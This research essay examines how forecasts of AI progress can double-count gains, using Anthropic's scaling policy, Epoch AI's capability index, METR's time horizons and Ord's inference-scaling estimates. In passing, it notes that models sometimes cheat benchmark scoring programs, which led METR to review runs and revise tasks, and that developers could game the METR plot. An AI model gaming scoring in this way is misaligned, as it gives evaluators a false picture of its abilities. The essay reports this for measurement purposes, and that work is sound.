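For algorithmic progress, they cite Ho and colleagues, whose 95% interval is about 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold a year. That study covers 2012 to 2023 and measures how well models predict text, mostly from Wikipedia and newspapers. It doesn't measure how well they follow instructions or use a calculator.

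The factor for post-training comes from a footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic multiplies 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and "a further" 3 for post-training enhancements to get a 35-fold increase a year for 2018 to 2024. It links to Epoch AI's research for the first two factors but gives no support for the third, which it calls an informal estimate.

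The result depends heavily on whether the factor for algorithms already contains some of the factor for post-training:

| Share of the post-training gain already in the algorithm factor (in OOMs) | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5-fold | 6.4 OOMs |
| Half | 23.4-fold | 5.5 OOMs |
| All | 13.5-fold | 4.5 OOMs |

The two extremes differ by a factor of 81 after four years. A forecaster who wrongly used 40.5 would expect four years of progress to take about 2.8 years.

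The sources best support the top row or something close to it. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training from their estimate for algorithms, and Anthropic presented its factor of 3 as an addition to that estimate. Nothing in either source suggests that the estimate already includes the whole factor of 3.

Some overlap is still likely, mainly through data. Ho and colleagues' estimate includes the benefit of better training text. MacAskill and Moorhouse list synthetic data as a post-training enhancement, and Davidson and colleagues include data cleaning. A developer who finds a better way to clean mathematics papers can use the cleaned text in pre-training, fine-tuning or both, so the same discovery may raise both the algorithms and post-training factors.

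Gains from retrieval could also be counted twice. Retrieval lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts the next word, and Davidson and colleagues classify it as post-training when developers add it to a finished model. Its largest gain, 43, was on WikiText-103, one of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues use. Longer context windows, which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling, can also improve text prediction, but Ho and colleagues found broadly the same results when they varied context length. All this might justify a post-training factor somewhat below 3, but not dropping the factor altogether.

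### Is the post-training factor too high?

The 3-fold figure itself may be wrong, which is a bigger problem than overlap. Anthropic uses it in an average for the six years from early 2018 to early 2024, and 3-fold a year for six years compounds to 729-fold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that nearly all the enhancements in the study by Davidson and colleagues date from 2022 and 2023. If post-training had brought a typical gain of 5- to 30-fold by early 2024, the six-year average would be only 1.3- to 1.8-fold a year. Several enhancements together may well have brought more than 30-fold, and a few results exceed 729-fold on particular tests, but no one has shown a 729-fold gain across tasks in general.

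MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their account of past progress, apply the 3-fold annual rate only to the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This gives a gain of about 20-fold, well within the typical range. They later call the rate "purported" and leave it out of their main projections for the next decade.

They do use it in an estimate of how fast AI's total research effort could grow, where the double-counting is easier to see. They start with a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI researchers that the available chips could run. A factor of 10 comes from models needing less compute to run at a fixed level of ability, and a factor of 2.5 comes from additional chips. They write that including post-training would raise the 25 to 75.

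But part of their evidence for the factor of 10 is that the price of reaching a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about 500-fold in under three years. Prices at a fixed score are an outcome trend that already reflects better fine-tuning and prompting, so multiplying by 3 counts some of those gains twice.

Many enhancements also need more inference compute, so a given set of chips can run fewer copies of an AI researcher. In the verification study, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat one with 175 billion parameters, which counts as multiplying training compute by more than 26. However, generating and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the small model, or about seven times as much as one from the large model. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that developers can use extra inference compute either for more copies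 or for longer thinking. But to reach their figure of 75, they assign all of it to copies and still count the full gain from enhancements that may need longer thinking.

Anthropic used the 35-fold figure in its 2024 policy, which set a threshold for stronger safeguards at a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of average progress in one. Squaring 35 gave a threshold of roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year. Without the factor for post-training, the baseline would be about 12-fold and the threshold about 140-fold. If the baseline included post-training but the later measurement didn't, the pace of progress could double without the measured growth reaching the threshold.

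The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the acceleration by AI's aggregate capabilities, an outcome that can be defined without listing its drivers. Its example multiplies 3-fold increases in compute and algorithmic efficiency to get a 9-fold baseline, with no separate factor for post-training. These numbers are only an example, so they don't show that Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier estimate.

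### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, but most of his political ones had not. He expected large gains from letting models think for longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, within months. He also expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score he knew of then was about 60%, and by May 2026 a Google model had reached 94.3%. His central prediction is that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027.

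Compute is also roughly on course to meet Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the half an OOM a year (3.2-fold) in his count. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times (1.4 OOMs) more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Reaching the low end of his 2027 forecast, 2 OOMs, would take a run four times as large as Grok 4's.

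Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well for one made in 2024, but test scores reflect only the total gain, so they are weak evidence about whether he counted each gain once. Reasoning models belong under unhobbling, and since he gave unhobbling no number, almost any contribution from it would fit his forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites capability gains that came mainly from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Unhobbling may therefore have contributed more than he expected, and compute and algorithms less.

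Double-counting a gain could have made a forecast more accurate in these years, because progress was faster than most forecasters expected. Some of them, like Todd, added no bonus to the trend, and an unjustified bonus would have moved their forecasts closer to the truth.

Different sets of factors can also give the same total. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 4.5 for compute, 3 for pre-training efficiency and 3 for post-training to get 40.5-fold growth a year. If pre-training efficiency instead grew 6-fold a year, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval, and post-training added only 1.5-fold, the total would still be 40.5-fold, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases from a record of total progress. But if post-training stopped improving, growth would fall to 13.5-fold a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's case and 27-fold in the alternative, a 16-fold difference in effective compute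 after four years.

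## Do benchmark trends already include reasoning, tools and computer-use agents?

A forecaster who extends one outcome trend instead of multiplying factors still has to know which gains the measurement includes, and that depends on how the evaluators ran the models. The two main measures, METR's time horizon and the ECI, both include gains from reasoning. The time horizon also includes gains from tools and agent training, but the ECI includes them only in part. Both largely miss progress in operating ordinary software through the screen.

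### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty level should score 73%, and one a full unit above should score 88%.

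Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate C, D and α jointly by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They leave out any model with three or fewer scores, because the method depends on the same models being scored on different tests. If some models have scores on both an old, easy test and a newer, harder one, those scores link the two tests, and we can then compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model even if they have no test in common. The scale has no natural zero, so the team sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0. Epoch AI's public index is a rescaled version of this scale.

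The fit uses no information about release dates, training compute or training methods. If a model scores higher because its developer trained it to reason, its C rises just as it would if the gain came from a larger pre-training run.

### Which reasoning gains enter the index

Many models can answer at once or think first, and some offer several levels of effort. Epoch AI gives each setting its own score. Four models from Anthropic show how much the setting matters:

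| Model | ECI without extended thinking | ECI with extended thinking (token budget) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 139.2 (64,000) | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 | 140.2 (32,000) | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 140.6 (27,000) | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 142.5 (32,000) | 4.4 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues fit their trend to the frontier, meaning the models that had the highest capability when they came out. A setting with more thinking usually scores higher, so it is the one that sets the record, and its full benefit enters the trend. (More effort doesn't always help. GPT-5 scores 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort.)

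The frontier rose by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Based on the models that appear on both scales, this rate equals roughly 13 points a year on the public index. The 4.4 points that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains from thinking therefore equal about four months of frontier progress, and a forecaster who adds them to the frontier trend counts those months twice.

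The answer changes if the forecaster draws the trend through models that answer without extended thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored 138.1 fifteen months later. Extending that line leaves out the 4.4 points from thinking, so adding them once would be correct. But some of the 8.1-point rise may come from reinforcement learning, since training a model to reason can also improve its short answers. So the forecaster should add only the gain from thinking at the time of use, not the full gain from reasoning models.

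### Why tool gains enter the index only in part

Epoch AI produces some of the scores behind the ECI by running benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, and collects the rest from benchmark creators and model developers. Those outside results generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. A 2025 model may have had better tools than a 2023 model on the same test, in which case the fit attributes the whole difference in scores to the models.

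The index also summarises each model in one number, so it dilutes a gain that appears on only a few tests. Suppose a model scores near 50% on ten benchmarks with equal slopes, and better agent training raises one of those scores by 20 percentage points. The best-fitting value of C rises only as much as it would if all ten scores had risen by 2 points. Most of the agent gain becomes prediction error on that one benchmark.

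Errors of this kind appear in the data. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short of theirs. Ho, Denain and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. It also means the ECI can understate progress in a skill that developers focus on much more than others.

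### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from HCAST, RE-Bench and a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the work as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

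For a new model, METR considers scaffolds that include simple loops, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. The staff choose one using a few practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. This takes about 1,000 runs in total. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, and people review runs in which it may have cheated the scoring program.

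METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model's chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t grows. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the one at 50%, as Kwa and colleagues found, β is about 0.86. A model with a five-hour 50% horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 36% on a ten-hour task and 12% on a fifty-hour task.

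The curve averages over tasks on which success rates vary widely, even when the tasks take people similar amounts of time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is also based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. This is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty stays flat.

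### Which tool and agent gains enter the time horizon

METR runs models as agents, so its time-horizon trend already includes what they gain from having tools and learning to use them well. Whether the trend includes gains from better scaffolds depends on how evaluators test older models. If they always use the best scaffold available at the time, the trend includes progress in both scaffolds and models. If they rerun old models with a new scaffold, the older horizons rise too, and the trend shows only progress in models. Suppose a crude scaffold halved the measured horizon of a 2023 model, while a 2025 model ran with a good one. The evaluators' setup would then add one doubling to the trend between them, or half a doubling a year. Extending that trend assumes that setups will keep improving at the same pace.

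METR's comparison suggests that the choice between two competent setups matters fairly little. In early 2026, METR moved from its in-house software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. Of the five models compared, only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, the two setups gave nearly identical horizons for all three models that METR tested. All of these scaffolds were reasonable, so the comparison can't show how much a poor one would lower a model's results.

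The horizon includes gains from longer thinking only up to the token limit, and METR's check is meant to catch models that run out of tokens. But a company can spend far more on a hard problem than an evaluator would. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. If such budgets make longer tasks possible, METR's trend doesn't include the extra gain, and a forecaster who expects these budgets to become normal could add it.

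### What changed in the newer task suites

Version 1.1, from January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat the scoring, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty about strong models. For example, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

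METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others, which is a weakness. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Rerunning GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required large changes to the scaffold, so the long-run trend still uses their old results. Any gain from moving to modern tool-using scaffolds would therefore fall in the early part of that trend, and a forecaster who extends only the trend since 2023 would mostly avoid it.

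Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The new tasks in this revision call for judgement, which the older suite barely tested. A horizon that includes them may grow more slowly than one based on the older tasks, even if the models improve at the same pace. Forecasters who combine results from the two suites into one trend line could mistake the change of tasks for a slowdown.

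### When an agent bonus duplicates the trend

Adding a bonus for agents to the METR trend double-counts some progress when the forecast is also about agents doing software tasks with tools. But a forecaster might instead use a trend in multiple-choice science scores to predict how much office work AI will do. Each science question needs one answer and no tools, while an office task may take fifty steps, and a model that can't recover from a mistake at step ten will fail however much science it knows. The improvement that took GPT-4 from 5% to nearly 40% on METR's early agent tasks would hardly have appeared in science scores. The forecaster has to add an allowance for that kind of improvement or, preferably, switch to a trend in agent performance.

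A conversion can bring agent gains in unnoticed, even when the original trend consists mostly of questions and answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a formula that turns their capability estimates into METR time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on the team's scale, which the formula converts to a time horizon of about 181 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes on its first task suite and 214 on version 1.1. The team derived the formula by matching capability estimates to horizons that METR had measured with tools and scaffolds, so its coefficients, 3.69 and −4.58, already reflect how much agents gained as general capability rose. Anyone who converts a future ECI score with the formula and then multiplies the horizon by a factor for agents counts that gain twice.

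An agent bonus would be justified only if models began gaining more time horizon per unit of capability than before. The relation between capability and time horizon is strong (R² = 0.85 on models the team kept out of the fit) but not exact. Single benchmarks usually predict time horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-Bench Verified scores predicted it worse than guessing the average would have, even though both measures deal with software, so tests that look alike can evidently capture different gains.

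### Computer use needs its own trend

METR's agents mostly work through a command line and code. A computer-use agent has to read a screen, find the right button and notice when a window hasn't opened. Better long-range planning helps with both kinds of work, but better screen reading would hardly affect METR's time horizon on software tasks.

In 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains, including mathematics, science questions, self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Many coding and reasoning benchmarks had horizons of an hour or more, while the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena had horizons of only about two minutes.

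The gap between a two-minute horizon for computer use and a one-hour horizon for software is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would stay about 20 months behind. Someone forecasting office work done through the screen should therefore start with the computer-use horizon and its own growth rate. Starting with the software horizon and adding a bonus for computer-use agents would add a gain to a starting point that is already about 30 times too high.

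OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs and operating systems. When researchers introduced it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By the end of 2025, the best result was 72.6%, level with the human figure. This rise already includes whatever models gained from reasoning, training on screens and better scaffolds, so extending the trend and then adding a bonus for computer use would count those gains twice.

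OSWorld's tasks are also short and simple, so reaching the human score doesn't mean that a model can do a day of office work. Scores are already so high that the benchmark can show little further progress. Forecasters now need longer tasks to tell whether computer use is catching up with coding.

The ECI includes computer use only through benchmarks that test it, and only for models with results on those benchmarks. Because of the dilution described above, a large improvement in computer use that left science and mathematics scores unchanged would change the index very little.

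### What the measures miss or exaggerate

Saturation makes METR's figures above 16 hours unreliable. It affects the ECI less because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. But most models score close to zero on new benchmarks at first, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method then probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

Training aimed at a benchmark can exaggerate progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the early suite had very few tasks at some lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 0% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six of them, mostly cybersecurity contests. The HCAST paper describes its tasks, so a developer could train on similar contests and lengthen its model's measured horizon. The model would be better at cybersecurity, but the longer horizon would look like a general improvement at software work. I know of no evidence in that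 essay that a developer did this deliberately.

The human times can also bias the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. This affects all the horizons and has little effect on growth. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which is a more serious bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the trend shows.

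The largest omission from benchmarks is work without clear feedback. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks need such a program too. The skills that improve fastest are therefore also the easiest to measure. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. For example, a maintainer can reject code that passes every test. A forecaster who applies a benchmark trend to ordinary jobs should usually lower the estimate to account for this, whatever the correct allowance for agents is.

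### How far do benchmark horizons exceed those at work?

Naam's estimates from November 2026 are 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. They come from comparing ECI scores, converted into METR time horizons, with the companies' data on how their own staff use AI. Each comparison uses the same models and an 80% success threshold on both sides. By the same comparison, the time horizons forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, which describes a very rapid takeoff of AI research, were over 110 times too long.

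Naam also compared the companies with the frontier on 1 September, when the converted ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google, so their implied internal horizons are only about 12 and 9 minutes.

His OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report on coding agents in the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the underlying success rates, for tasks that agents completed without human help:

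| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can use these rates to roughly check Naam's figures for OpenAI. If we place each band at its midpoint on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two October points, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Naam's figures imply 12 minutes, which is close to the 16 we get, so his very short internal horizon for OpenAI is plausible. However, two points are very few for fitting a curve, and 16 minutes is well outside the range they cover. The check also doesn't test the Google ratio, which Naam bases on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

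The same calculation puts the 50% horizon for March at about 51 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 13. Over seven months, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizon barely moved, which fits Naam's argument that progress at work is much slower than on benchmarks. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which isn't far from METR's pace since 2023.

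Part of the gap comes from measuring at 80% success. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon on METR's tasks and, by this rough fit, about an eighth on OpenAI's work. At 50% success, the ratio would fall from 33 to around 20.

The best reply to Naam is that the two sides measure different things. METR's human times come from people new to the project, while a company's estimate may assume a researcher who knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume familiarity with the code, this difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 2 to 7.

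Some tasks at work may also be impossible as assigned, because the idea was wrong or the data didn't exist. METR tries to remove such tasks. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks would raise the 80% horizon in the rough fit from 16 minutes to 26. People may also step in to redirect an agent that would have finished unaided, which lowers the measured success rate too.

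The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 130 hours, about eight times the longest horizon that METR considers reliable on its 228-task suite. So Naam is partly comparing work at OpenAI with an extrapolation rather than with measured benchmark performance.

None of these replies removes the gap entirely. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, which is a core part of software engineering. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because systems that complete some tasks of that length may still fail most of them.

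A forecast of ordinary work therefore needs to discount the benchmark horizon, and adding a bonus for agents would move the forecast in the wrong direction. A fixed 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which at METR's pace since 2023 would delay a given horizon at work by nearly two years. If differences in context explain most of the ratio and the real gap is threefold, the delay is about seven months. The growth rate needs a separate correction only if horizons at work really are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons. OpenAI's figures are evidence of slower growth at 80% success, but much weaker evidence of it at 50%.

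### Which gains are already counted

| Driver | In the ECI? | In METR's time horizon? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or more efficient pre-training | Yes | Yes | Adjust only if its pace will differ from the pace during the trend |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Yes | Yes | The trend must include reasoning models |
| Longer thinking | Yes | Yes | The ECI trend must use thinking settings; METR's token limit excludes gains from larger budgets |
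| Tools and scaffolds | Partly | Yes | The ECI includes them only through benchmarks run with tools; the horizon includes only scaffolds of the kind METR used |
| Training as an agent | Partly | Yes, for software tasks | Converting the ECI into a time horizon brings this gain in |
| Computer use through the screen | Only a little | Mostly no | Use a separate trend, such as OSWorld, until its scores approach the maximum |
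| Judgement on work without clear feedback | Only a little | Mostly no before November 2026 | Discount the benchmark trend when forecasting ordinary jobs |

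## How much of the gain from reasoning models comes from thinking longer?

Reasoning models' gains on the ECI and METR's time horizon have two sources. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model's answers even when they stay the same length. It also teaches the model to make good use of much longer chains of thought, which improve the answers further. Developers pay for the training once, but the longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

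Some of the gain from reasoning models appears only when a model has had RL training and also thinks for longer. Forecasters sometimes extend separate trends for RL and inference compute, then add the two, which counts this joint gain twice if both trends include it.

### What were reasoning models worth in training compute?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models would have with about ten times the pre-training compute. The estimate covers GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and the mathematics contest OTIS Mock AIME.

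To get this figure, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating test scores to pre-training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from. The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and dividing this by the ordinary model's actual compute gives the compute-equivalent gain. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

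The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 across pairs and tests, and pairing the models involved some guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch couldn't fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because it had too few data points.

The curve may also make the gain look too small. Newer models in a family tend to have better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve plots their whole improvement against compute alone. Suppose one model has ten times the compute of its predecessor and methods three times as efficient. Its effective compute is 30 times greater, but on the curve the improvement corresponds to only 10 times the compute. If reasoning training then brings an equally large improvement, the estimated gain will be equivalent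 to 10 times the compute when it should be 30.

A factor of ten doesn't apply to every skill either. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of all the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had matched pairs showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped models write fiction or guess where someone took a photograph.

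Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If a tenfold gain is split evenly on a logarithmic scale, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. The tenfold gain already includes longer thinking, so a forecaster who multiplies it by another 3 for inference counts that part twice.

### Reading the two effects off a graph

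Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training could come from the extra length. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this length difference in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025).

Ord plotted test scores against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and the point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies a little below it. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the gain from RL at a fixed answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

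On MATH, RL at a fixed length added 6 percentage points, and answers up to 30 times as long added another 28. On GPQA Diamond, the two gains were 9 and 15 points, and on Mock AIME they were 4 and 45. By this method, longer thinking accounts for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total gains on the three benchmarks, respectively.

At least half of the disagreement with Epoch AI on MATH comes from how we each count those slightly longer answers. The line rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens, so the first doubling or tripling adds about 6 to 9 points. If we attribute those points to training, as Epoch AI did, training's share of the gain rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Measuring in percentage points instead of compute may explain some of the rest.

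A straight line can't be right near the bottom of the scale, and this matters most on Mock AIME, where the older model scored only about 9%. Ord reports that with any S-shaped curve, RL's share of the gain is still much smaller than the share from longer thinking. A rough check supports this. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were 2 times as long as the older model's without extended thinking, where it scored 22%, and 30 times as long with the largest thinking budget, where it scored 58%. A logistic curve through those two scores puts the RL gain at about 7 points, compared with 4 using a straight line.

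### Would the split change if longer thinking came first?

Ord's method adds training first and longer thinking second, so it credits longer thinking with any gain that depends on both. Because the two changes help each other, adding them in the reverse order can give a very different split. Calculating that split requires knowing how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score if it wrote 30 times as much, which Ord's data don't include. The table shows the extreme case in which the older model gains nothing from the extra length. Each pair of numbers gives the points credited to training and then to longer thinking.

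| Test | Total gain | Training added first | Longer thinking added first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 and 28 | 34 and 0 | 20 and 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 and 15 | 24 and 0 | 16.5 and 7.5 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 and 45 | 49 and 0 | 26.5 and 22.5 |

On Mock AIME, longer thinking accounts for 92% of the gain if training is counted first, and none of it if longer thinking is counted first. The second figure is probably too low, because ordinary models can also gain from extra tokens, for example through majority voting. If the older model could gain 10 points this way, averaging the two orders would attribute 21.5 points to training and 27.5 to longer thinking.

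Ord's figures therefore measure something narrower than the title of his essay suggests. They show how much of its score a trained model would lose if it had to keep its answers short, but not what longer thinking would have achieved without the training. Ord stresses that RL made the long chains useful.

On Mock AIME, the trained model scores 49 points higher than its predecessor, and 45 of those points depend on longer thinking. A forecaster who credits 49 points to RL and another 45 to inference counts those 45 points twice and gets a total gain of 94 instead of 49.

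### Exchange rates between three kinds of compute

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates how much RL compute it takes to match a given increase in inference compute. OpenAI had announced o1 with two graphs of its scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in each, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with inference compute but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

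RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later OpenAI graph, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 training to o3, which fits this rate.

Ord then adds pre-training, using earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute brings about the same benefit as 100 times as much training compute. This gives three increases of roughly equal value:

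| Kind of compute | Increase | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100-fold | 2 |
| Inference | 1,000-fold | 3 |
| RL | 1,000,000-fold | 6 |

We can use these rates to check Epoch AI's estimate. A 30-fold increase in answer length is about 1.5 OOMs of inference, which at Ord's rate is equivalent to 1 OOM of pre-training, or a factor of ten. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for training and longer thinking combined. Both figures are rough, but they describe much the same gain. A forecaster who credits reasoning models with a factor of ten, then adds another factor of ten because they use 30 times as many tokens, overestimates effective compute by a factor of ten.

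The RL rate may already include some of the benefit of longer thinking. OpenAI's graph doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each stage of training. If they grew longer during training, adding the full inference curve to the RL curve would count that benefit twice.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measures the rate at which inference compute trades off against training compute in more recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 OOMs. Either figure is fairly close to Ord's 1.5. However, larger models usually need more compute per token, so the difference in inference compute is smaller than the difference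 in tokens.

The RL rate has weaker support. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of RL at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If developers have doubled the slope since o1, the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute shrinks to 100-fold, and RL becomes as effective per order of magnitude as inference.

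### When no number of tokens is enough

An exchange rate applies only if a weaker model can match a stronger one by thinking for long enough. A forecaster who works on an AI timelines model replied to Ord by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, which the timelines model treats as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If all of that gain had come from pre-training, Ord's rates would imply that GPT-4 could match GPT-5 with a million times as much inference compute.

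METR's graph of time horizon against spending suggests that GPT-4 couldn't match GPT-5 by spending more. GPT-4 isn't on the graph, but the newer GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 reaches more than two hours. On ten-minute tasks, GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive than GPT-4o, though the graph probably overstates its price. On two-hour tasks, no practical amount of spending would let GPT-4o catch up. The exchange rate is therefore close to one for short tasks and effectively infinite for long ones, so a rate measured on contest questions is a poor guide to the rate on long software projects.

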